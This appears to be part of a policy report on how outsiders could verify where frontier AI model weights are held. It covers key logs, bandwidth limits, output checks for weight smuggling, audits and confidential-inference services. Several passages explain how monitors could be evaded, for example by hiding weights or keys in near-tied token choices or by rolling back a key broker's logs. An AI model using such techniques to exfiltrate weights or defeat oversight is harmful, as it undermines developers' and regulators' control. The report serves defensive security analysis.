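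A verifier can prove that a particular device holds nothing else by sending it enough random data to fill its entire storage, then requesting a hash of that data combined with a new nonce. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that answers correctly has no room for anything else. At 100 gigabytes a second, filling a petabyte of storage would take just under three hours. The verifier must know the device's true capacity and make sure that no other machine is helping it answer.

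The test proves only that the device is empty now. The result would be the same if an engineer had copied the weights to another disk the day before. If training ends on 1 March and the witness arrives on 8 March, anyone with access to the cluster has had a week to copy the finished weights, and longer to copy nearly finished checkpoints. The witness therefore also needs evidence about that period, such as access logs and records of outgoing traffic.

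### Key logs and cloned machines

A log of every key release is most useful if the weights were encrypted from the start, because every readable copy then needs the key and the log should list every machine that received it. If the developer encrypts the weights only after training, the log does not cover copies made before then.

The log also has to survive tampering by whoever runs the key broker's host machine. A broker in a TEE encrypts the records it saves to disk. The host can't read or edit them, but it can restore an older version (a rollback) or start two brokers from the same records (cloning).

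Suppose the broker has recorded 998 releases, and a dishonest operator saves a copy of its records. The operator then uses forged attestation reports to obtain the key for two unprotected machines, and the broker records these as releases 999 and 1,000. The operator shuts the broker down and restores the saved copy, so the log ends at 998 again. The next two honest releases are then numbered 999 and 1,000.

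State-continuity techniques prevent the host from restarting the key broker with old records. One technique uses a counter that can only go up, stored where the host cannot reset it. The broker saves the counter's value with its records and refuses to start if the saved value is out of date. Alternatively, the broker can submit each key release to an independent transparency log and wait for a signed receipt before it sends the key. An outsider can then check that the release numbers have no gaps and that no number appears twice with different details.

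Anti-cloning rules can also apply to the machines that run the model. The broker could give each chip a single, time-limited permission and refuse a second request from the same identity while the first is valid. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) lists chip-level "single-instance enforcement" among the measures against covert large-scale deployment. Such rules limit how many protected copies are running, but they have no effect on an unencrypted file on an office disk, because opening it requires no permission from the broker.

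### Limits on outbound traffic

A limit on outgoing data makes it slow to steal the weights over the network. The time needed to send a file is

time = file size in bits ÷ bits per second

A hypothetical model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Sending it out at 100 megabits per second would take 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. The table also shows the same model with its weights rounded to four bits.

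| Total outgoing traffic allowed | 1 terabyte | 500 gigabytes (four-bit weights) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 11 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 46 days |
| 0.1 megabits per second | 2.5 years | 1.3 years |

RAND's limit of 50 gigabytes a month for isolated networks at its highest security level averages about 0.15 megabits per second. At that rate, transferring the full weight file would take 20 months.

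A limit on outbound network traffic has to apply to all the machines together. If 10,000 servers each hold the weights and may each send 1 megabit per second, a thief who controls them all can take a different piece from each and have the whole 1-terabyte file in about 13 minutes. A network limit also doesn't stop anyone from carrying out a drive.

Anthropic announced its limits on 22 May 2025, according to Crouse's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (2025). Anthropic said its security systems can block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use points to a theft. Its full report on the new measures calls the limits an "experimental" control. The announcement gave no rate, so an outsider can't tell which row of the table applies. Anthropic also said that setting the limits had the side benefit of forcing it to work out how data leaves its internal systems.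 A developer has to do the same work to compile an inventory of its copies.

Traffic limits also make witnessed destruction more convincing. With a limit of 1 megabit per second, at most 76 gigabytes could leave over the network in the week between 1 and 8 March, less than a tenth of the full file.

### Whether a limit can prove itself

A developer could run its network gateway, the machine that all outgoing traffic passes through, in a confidential VM. The gateway's attestation report would then identify the software that limits outgoing traffic, and an outsider could read the code. This would be good evidence that the gateway enforces the limit, but it would not reveal a second cable that bypasses the gateway.

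For rented machines, the cloud provider's billing records can help because they also cover network use. Ansari also considers having the chips measure data transfers themselves. NVIDIA's H100 already counts the data it sends over NVLink and PCIe, but NVIDIA designed those counters for debugging, and anyone with access to the chip's firmware interfaces can reach them. A stronger proposal would put a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. Nobody has yet shown how much this would slow the chip down.

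For a developer's own data centre, external meters seem the most practical choice. An inspector could trace the fibre cables that leave the building, attach a sealed meter to each, and read the totals remotely. The meters only need to count bytes, so they work on encrypted traffic and reveal no user data. This is much easier than checking every machine, because a building has far fewer outgoing cables than servers. The inspector would still have to look for hidden cables and radio links.

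An extra 500 gigabytes of outbound traffic would stand out on a research cluster, but servers that answer millions of users may send more than that on an ordinary day. Thieves could also try to hide the weights in the model's answers.

### Checking answers for smuggled weights

A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the server chooses among the likely ones using random numbers generated from a seed. Anyone with the same model, prompt and seed should get the same token. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses this to detect a hacked server that leaks the weights by encoding them in its choice of tokens.

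In one design, the gateway logs each prompt, answer and seed. A separate, isolated verification server recomputes a random sample of the answers with a trusted copy of the model, and the security team reviews large differences. A GPU can typically check an answer three to ten times faster than it can write one, because it can process the finished answer all at once.

Honest servers can produce different tokens from the same computation. GPUs round numbers and may add them in a different order each time, which changes the tokens' scores slightly and can flip the choice when two tokens are almost tied. A thief can hide data in these near-ties, for example by sending the expected token for a 0 and the runner-up for a 1. Rinberg and colleagues therefore estimate how likely honest rounding is to produce each token, and flag the unlikely ones.

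The paper's check was tested on open models with 3 to 30 billion weights. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it cut the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of what the traffic could otherwise carry, slowing theft by a factor of at least 200. For a 1-terabyte model and about a terabyte of outgoing traffic a day, stealing the weights would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper gives two different false-positive rates, 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the introduction. Across a million honest tokens, those rates would produce 10,000 and 100 false flags respectively.

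The result assumes that the thief controls the inference server but has no physical access and no side channels. It also assumes that the log and the verification server are secure, and that the thief can't predict which answers the verification server will check.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) retested the 2025 rule with an alarm that went off at the first token the rule classed as dangerous. Warr, who works at Anthropic, also co-wrote the 2025 paper, which had left open how to combine flags over time. The test used simulated streams of 250 answers from four models. When the thief did not know the seed, the alarm missed every stream used for theft and went off on every honest one. The rule calls a token dangerous only if it is both unlikely under the seed and outside the model's top eight choices. The thief always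 picked from the model's top choices, while rounding errors in honest streams sometimes produced a less likely token.

Their own monitor combines weak evidence from many answers into a running score. The score rises when an answer contains an unexpected token at a point where the choice was not close, and falls otherwise. The alarm goes off when the score reaches 200 times its starting value. This keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, however long the monitor runs, provided the traffic still resembles the honest sample used to calibrate it. The monitor caught every stream from the thief without the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms.

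A thief who knows the seed can confine the hidden data to near-ties. The results of this attack depended heavily on the model, and the table shows the fastest such leak tested on each model.

| Model | Hidden bits per token | Stolen streams caught within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | 0% |

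The two models at the bottom use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only part of the model for each token. They produced more mismatches during honest operation, which made theft harder to detect. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that four models are too few to show that the design is the cause.

Leaking a terabyte of model weights through answers at 0.03 bits per token would take about 260 trillion tokens. If a token averages four bytes, a fleet that sends out a terabyte of answers a day produces 250 billion tokens daily, so the theft would take nearly three years. By then newer models may have overtaken the stolen one, though a model that could help build weapons might still be dangerous. Monitoring over that period might also catch the leak.

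A decryption key is much smaller than the weights, so it is easier to leak through the model's output. At about 0.03 bits per token, a 32-byte key could leak in about 8,500 tokens, roughly the length of a long article. A thief who had already copied the encrypted weights from cloud storage could then decrypt them. The developer can reduce this risk by wiping the key from memory before the program that generates answers starts.

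Outsiders can do little to verify output checks independently, because the verification server needs the weights. They must either receive a copy, which would also need protection, or rely on the developer's results. Running the verification server in a TEE would at least let them confirm which checking program produced the results. Anthropic (2026) reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it had a working prototype for confirming which weights produced an answer on its live service. The stated purpose was to detect attackers who alter a model, but the same check could help against smuggling.

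### Audits, interviews and whistleblowers

An auditor can start with the developer's inventory of copies, which should already be part of the evidence package, and confirm that each declared copy is where the developer says it is. To find undeclared copies, it is more useful to start from the machines. The auditor picks storage systems at random, looks for very large files and asks which inventory entry each belongs to. The auditor has to look at file sizes and formats as well as published hashes, because a hash search would miss a rounded or fine-tuned version. Staff may also know about copies that no log or chip records.

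This is a good way to find a backup that an engineer made and forgot. Interviews are less likely to uncover it because nobody remembers it, but they work better for copies that people know about. An auditor can ask a training engineer, a storage administrator and a researcher separately where they would go for last month's checkpoint, and compare their answers with the inventory.

If a developer deliberately hides a copy, the people who maintain it have to keep quiet. Suppose 20 people know, and each has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is

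1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 0.33

or 33%. If legal protection and a confidential channel to the regulator raised each person's chance to 10%, the total would be 88%. With only two people in on the secret, it would rise from 4% to just 19%. These figures treat the decisions as independent, which is optimistic, because people who work together may share the same fears and loyalties.

Tips can reveal things that a company's own monitoring has missed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how, in April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that contractors at data-labelling companies had obtained an access key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. The route had been open for several weeks. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of hearing about it and closed the route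 the same day. Nobody took any weights, but a tip could also expose an undeclared copy.

Whistleblowers also need a rule that covers what they have seen. Anthropic's proposed legal framework of June 2026 counts "unauthorized exfiltration" of a model's weights as a critical safety incident. A reporting duty based on that definition would cover theft, but probably not an extra copy that managers had approved and left out of the inventory. To cover such copies, a regulator would have to make false inventories reportable too.

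### Which suspect each method constrains

The table ranks the methods by how much they constrain a developer that overstates its protection, from most to least. The ranking assumes that an outsider can choose the auditors and install the meters.

| Method | Overstating developer | Thief | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews and protected reporting | Strong if many people know of the copy | Some, since accomplices may talk | Usable now |
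| Confidential training | Strong, except against hardware attacks and a second training run | Very strong | Proposal |
| Inventory audits | Good for forgotten copies, poor for hidden ones | Some, by removing easy targets | Usable now |
| Traffic limits with outside meters | Moderate, since staff can carry out drives | Strong on research clusters | Limits in use at Anthropic; meters would need site access |
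| Key logs with state continuity | Weak unless the weights were encrypted from the start | Good for detecting misuse of keys | Parts exist |
| Witnessed destruction | Weak, because copies may already exist | Good, as fewer copies remain | Usable now |
| Anti-cloning rules | Almost none | Some, against cloned machines | Parts exist |
| Output checks | Almost none | Strong against slow theft through a hacked server | Prototype |

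The order of priority changes when the concern is theft. Confidential training would come first if it were available. Until it is, traffic limits and output checks protect against remote hackers, and witnessed destruction removes copies that someone might steal later.

The technical methods rank low as checks on the developer, mostly because the developer operates them. Ansari found that mechanisms for governing models in use similarly worked only if the deployer cooperated. A regulator that could choose only one method should probably choose protected reporting, which needs no new hardware and can reveal unlisted machines.

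## What developers and cloud providers let outsiders check today

Outsiders can use attestation only if a developer runs its model in TEEs and shares the evidence. By December 2026 several developers had launched or announced confidential inference, mainly to keep prompts and answers private. A TEE that hides a customer's prompt from the host's administrators also hides the weights in its memory. Whether outsiders can confirm this depends on who receives the attestation reports and what the developer discloses about the rest of the system.

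### The standard services

Most businesses use a frontier model through an API, an interface that accepts prompts over the internet and returns answers. Ansari compared the documentation of four such services, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (Vertex AI) and Amazon (Bedrock), as of 22 May 2026, and found that none offered TEE-protected inference through its API. Google rents out confidential VMs and lets customers use them in Vertex AI's development environment, but not for the Gemini models that Vertex AI serves. Amazon offers Nitro Enclaves but does not let Bedrock customers run inference in them.

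Ansari blames product decisions rather than missing technology, and estimates that the companies could comply within two to three years if a regulator required TEE-protected inference. That seems reasonable for models on NVIDIA GPUs but may be optimistic for models on Trainium, because a Nitro report does not cover the accelerator. Ansari also considered twelve combinations of an attacker's role and resources. Attestation of inference was relevant to nine and gave adequate protection in two.

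For now, customers of the standard services mostly get certificates from conventional audits. Anthropic, for instance, publishes a SOC 2 Type II certification, for which an accounting firm examines a company's security controls over several months. Some services also let customers choose the region that handles their requests. Ansari points out that the resulting records show where the service accepted and routed a request, but not which hardware processed it.

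These findings are only as current as the documentation they rely on, and OpenAI's position has since changed. The findings for Vertex AI could also change once customers can use Google's confidential TPU system.

### OpenAI

OpenAI presented its Private Inference service at DevDay on 29 September 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that a small group of business customers began testing it in November. OpenAI says the service processes their prompts in "attested confidential environments" that its own staff cannot see inside.

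This service is running, but according to *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, a report from the Chinese news outlet IT之家, OpenAI has not disclosed its technical design, participating customers, launch date or price. The public therefore can't tell which chips the service uses, whether the customer's own software checks the attestation reports, or whether anyone outside OpenAI may read the code.

OpenAI has presented the service as protection for customers' data and made no comparable promise about the weights, although in 2024 it called for weights that stay encrypted until they reach a GPU. The weights would probably gain some protection anyway, since the model has to run in the same TEE as the prompts, but only on the servers that run the service. If OpenAI used 100 of 10,000 servers for Private Inference, the other 9,900 could still hold the same weights in ordinary memory. The project's leader said OpenAI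 was acquiring more confidential computing capacity to expand the service.

A companion system, Private Safety Processing, checks customers' requests for misuse without giving OpenAI's staff access to them. The customer controls the encrypted storage, and OpenAI sees only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer shares more. The system protects conversation records but provides no evidence of where the weights are.

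Tetali, who heads OpenAI's Private Stack team, calls the use of such technologies "an open area of exploration" in the abstract of a talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*. The abstract lists software updates and where to place trust boundaries among the unsolved problems. An outsider would need answers on both before relying on OpenAI's attestation reports.

### Anthropic

Anthropic has published a more detailed design than OpenAI but has not announced a service that uses it. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), which introduced its paper with Pattern Labs, gave model weight security and user privacy as the two reasons for the work. Anthropic called the post a sketch of its research and said it was too soon to predict which features might follow.

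The system Anthropic was building would have protected the weights from fewer people than the paper's design would. Accelerators could not yet share a host's encrypted memory reliably, so Anthropic planned to depend on its cloud providers for physical security and the hypervisor. An attestation report from such a system could show an outsider that Anthropic's approved loader was running, but not that the cloud provider was unable to read the weights.

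Anthropic was also exploring a version in which other parties would check the trusted code and run their own key servers. This would be a large step for outsiders, because an auditor could then refuse to release a key to software it had not approved. No public report suggests that Anthropic has done this.

In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of prompts and answers from its strongest models to help it detect cyberattacks. In November it released an early version of its newest privacy product, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets business customers keep this data in their own cloud accounts. According to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, the customer holds the encryption keys while Anthropic's software scans the data at intervals. Anthropic receives an alert about a suspected attack but cannot open the conversation.

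Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) says these safeguards will work with Claude on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as Anthropic's own platform. Customers will be able to control their conversation records on all of these services, but they will get no evidence about how any of them protects Claude's weights.

Anthropic may be preparing to do more. LeMagIT's *IA et informatique confidentielle* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic would absorb OPAQUE's technology and teams to secure the workflows of AI agents. OPAQUE is the company behind the Weight Custody Manifest. If the manifest moves to Anthropic too, other developers may be less willing to treat it as a neutral standard.

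### Google and Meta

Google runs a confidential computing service for consumers called Private AI Compute. As of late 2025, it had not published the service's source code, so the public had to rely on a summary of NCC Group's review. Apple, by comparison, publishes the binaries that run on its Private Cloud Compute servers.

Google Cloud also rents confidential machines with NVIDIA GPUs, called Confidential G4, to companies that bring their own software and models. It quotes one customer, Vertebrae, which chose them because it had to show its own users signed reports from both the processor and the GPU. A developer could rent such machines to keep its weights from Google's administrators. The developer would receive the reports, and outsiders would see them only if the developer shared them.

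Meta's Private Processing runs the models behind some of WhatsApp's AI features, such as message summaries, in confidential VMs so that Meta cannot read users' messages. Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to examine the system and let it publish the findings, which is more than most developers have done.

The reviewers found that early versions did not put a fresh nonce from the user's device into the attestation report, so an attacker who had physically extracted a server's private key could have kept using it with an old report. Meta fixed this. The reviewers also rated the lack of reproducible builds a high-severity problem. Meta had made some progress on this by late 2025 but had not finished.

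In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), who write for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, contrast such services with end-to-end encryption, in which only the people in a conversation hold the keys. Their concern is the privacy of messages. The comparison is even less favourable for weights, because a WhatsApp user can decline to send a message, whereas Meta already has its models.

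### Microsoft and xAI

Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud. Ansari left this service out of the comparison because it is largely OpenAI's product with Microsoft's access controls around it, so the finding about the other four services does not show what Azure offers.

Microsoft was early to try confidential inference, announcing a preview for Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, in September 2024. The preview could protect a customer's recordings, but it couldn't show that the weights stayed in a controlled environment, because OpenAI had already published them. Azure also rents out confidential VMs with H100s, which Biderman and colleagues used for their speed tests. As on Google's cloud, the customer renting the machine receives the attestation reports.

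xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 states that the company's security is sufficient to stop a motivated attacker without a state's backing from stealing critical model information. That is a commitment about weights, which is more than a privacy service provides. But a reader has no way to test it, and it does not cover theft by states.

### Proprietary models on other companies' machines

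Developers have the strongest commercial reason to use attestation when a model runs on hardware that a customer controls. NVIDIA wrote its reference design for this case and compares it with the two usual choices, an API and an open model. A customer that uses an API has to send its data to the developer, while one that downloads an open model keeps its data but also gets the weights. With confidential computing, the developer can deliver an encrypted model and the customer can keep its data on its own premises.

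In NVIDIA's design, the attestation report goes to the service that releases the key to the weights. The customer can also verify that the approved software is running. But the model's owner keeps control of the source code, so the customer may have to trust a hash without knowing what the program does. The design gives no role to regulators or the public. NVIDIA names no frontier developer that uses it.

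Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a similar arrangement and claims it guarantees that the host's administrators never see the model. That claim is too strong when the hardware is in a customer's own building, because an administrator there may also be able to attach a recording device to the memory bus.

In April 2025 Google said that businesses would be able to run Gemini in their own data centres on NVIDIA Blackwell servers, with confidential computing protecting both the customer's prompts and Google's model. Because the customer controls the building, Google would need to see attestation reports from those machines before releasing a decryption key. The announcement is evidence that a frontier developer considers the approach workable, but not that every installation uses it as described.

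The encrypted version of Cohere's Model Vault, launched in September 2026, is the best documented service of this type, though Cohere designed it to protect prompts. Each customer gets its own confidential VM, with an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode. Cohere's *Security Model* lists Cohere among the parties the customer does not have to trust.

The customer's software waits for Intel Trust Authority's result before it sends a prompt, and the customer can use another Intel service to check Trust Authority itself. Cohere warns that side channels, deep physical attacks and traffic patterns remain risks, and that some firmware from the hardware and cloud companies is closed-source.

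Cohere describes its build process and the programs inside the VM as open-source, so outsiders should be able to rebuild the programs and compare the hashes. But Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reported at the launch that Cohere planned to publish the full serving software but had not yet done so. Once it does, independent auditors could check the software for functions that export data.

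Such an audit could also cover the weights, but the security model includes no guarantees about them. The TEE should stop the cloud provider from reading the weights during inference. Cohere does not say whether it encrypts them in storage, who holds the key, or where else it keeps copies.

### Small services that anyone can audit

The public can check much more at a few small providers, which use attestation to win customers' trust. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how volunteers collect attestation reports from NEAR AI and Phala, compare the hashes with published source code, and look for anything the host could change without altering the report. These providers mainly serve open models, whose weights are not secret, but they show how outsiders can inspect a real service.

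In November 2026 an attacker ran malicious code inside NEAR AI's TEEs. NEAR AI runs its models with SGLang, an open-source program whose function for loading new weights can also execute code. NEAR AI had not set a password for this function, and a bug in another program let the attacker reach it. The TEEs worked as designed, and the vulnerable software was what NEAR AI had published.

A company called teemoon had been reviewing every NEAR AI release since July. It had noticed the missing password in August, but not that the function could run code or that outsiders could reach it. Its reviews are good evidence that public inspection finds real weaknesses but can miss the combination of facts that makes a weakness serious.

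Phala's failure was simpler. A researcher, HD Moore, placed fake secrets in prompts to many AI providers to see whether anyone would use them. Phala was apparently one of three providers that OpenRouter, which routes requests among providers, disconnected as a result. Its breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE, and the attacker got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the protected area. A customer who required a valid report for every connection should have been able to refuse that server.

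Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, by the company zkSecurity in 2025, and of no reward programme for finding flaws in them. In four reviews, one of them by Miller, volunteers missed a weakness in the encryption of Venice, a company that resells the two providers' services. A frontier developer that published its inference software could attract more reviewers, but a regulator should still pay for professional ones.

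### Who can check each part of the claim

The table applies the five parts of the custody claim to the services with enough public information to judge. It leaves out xAI, Azure's OpenAI service and Gemini on customers' premises, because the evidence about them is too old or too limited. "Anyone" means any member of the public can check, and "contract parties" means only customers, the model's owner or hired reviewers can. The entries for Vertex AI and Bedrock date from May 2026.

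| Service | Machines genuine and protected | Key goes only to them | Software keeps weights in | All declared machines, all the time | No other readable copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, OpenAI's standard API, Vertex AI, Bedrock | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all |
| OpenAI Private Inference (test phase) | Contract parties, if it works as announced | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all |
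| Google Private AI Compute | Contract parties | Not at all | Contract parties, in part | Not at all | Not at all |
| Meta Private Processing | Contract parties | Not at all | Contract parties, in part | Not at all | Not at all |
| Cohere Model Vault Encrypted | Contract parties | Not at all | Anyone, in part | Not at all | Not at all |
| Own model on Google's Confidential G4 | Contract parties | Contract parties | Contract parties | Contract parties | Not at all |
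| NVIDIA's design for customer sites | Contract parties | Contract parties | Contract parties | Contract parties, when the key is released | Not at all |
| NEAR AI and Phala (open models) | Anyone | Does not apply | Anyone | Anyone, in part | Does not apply |
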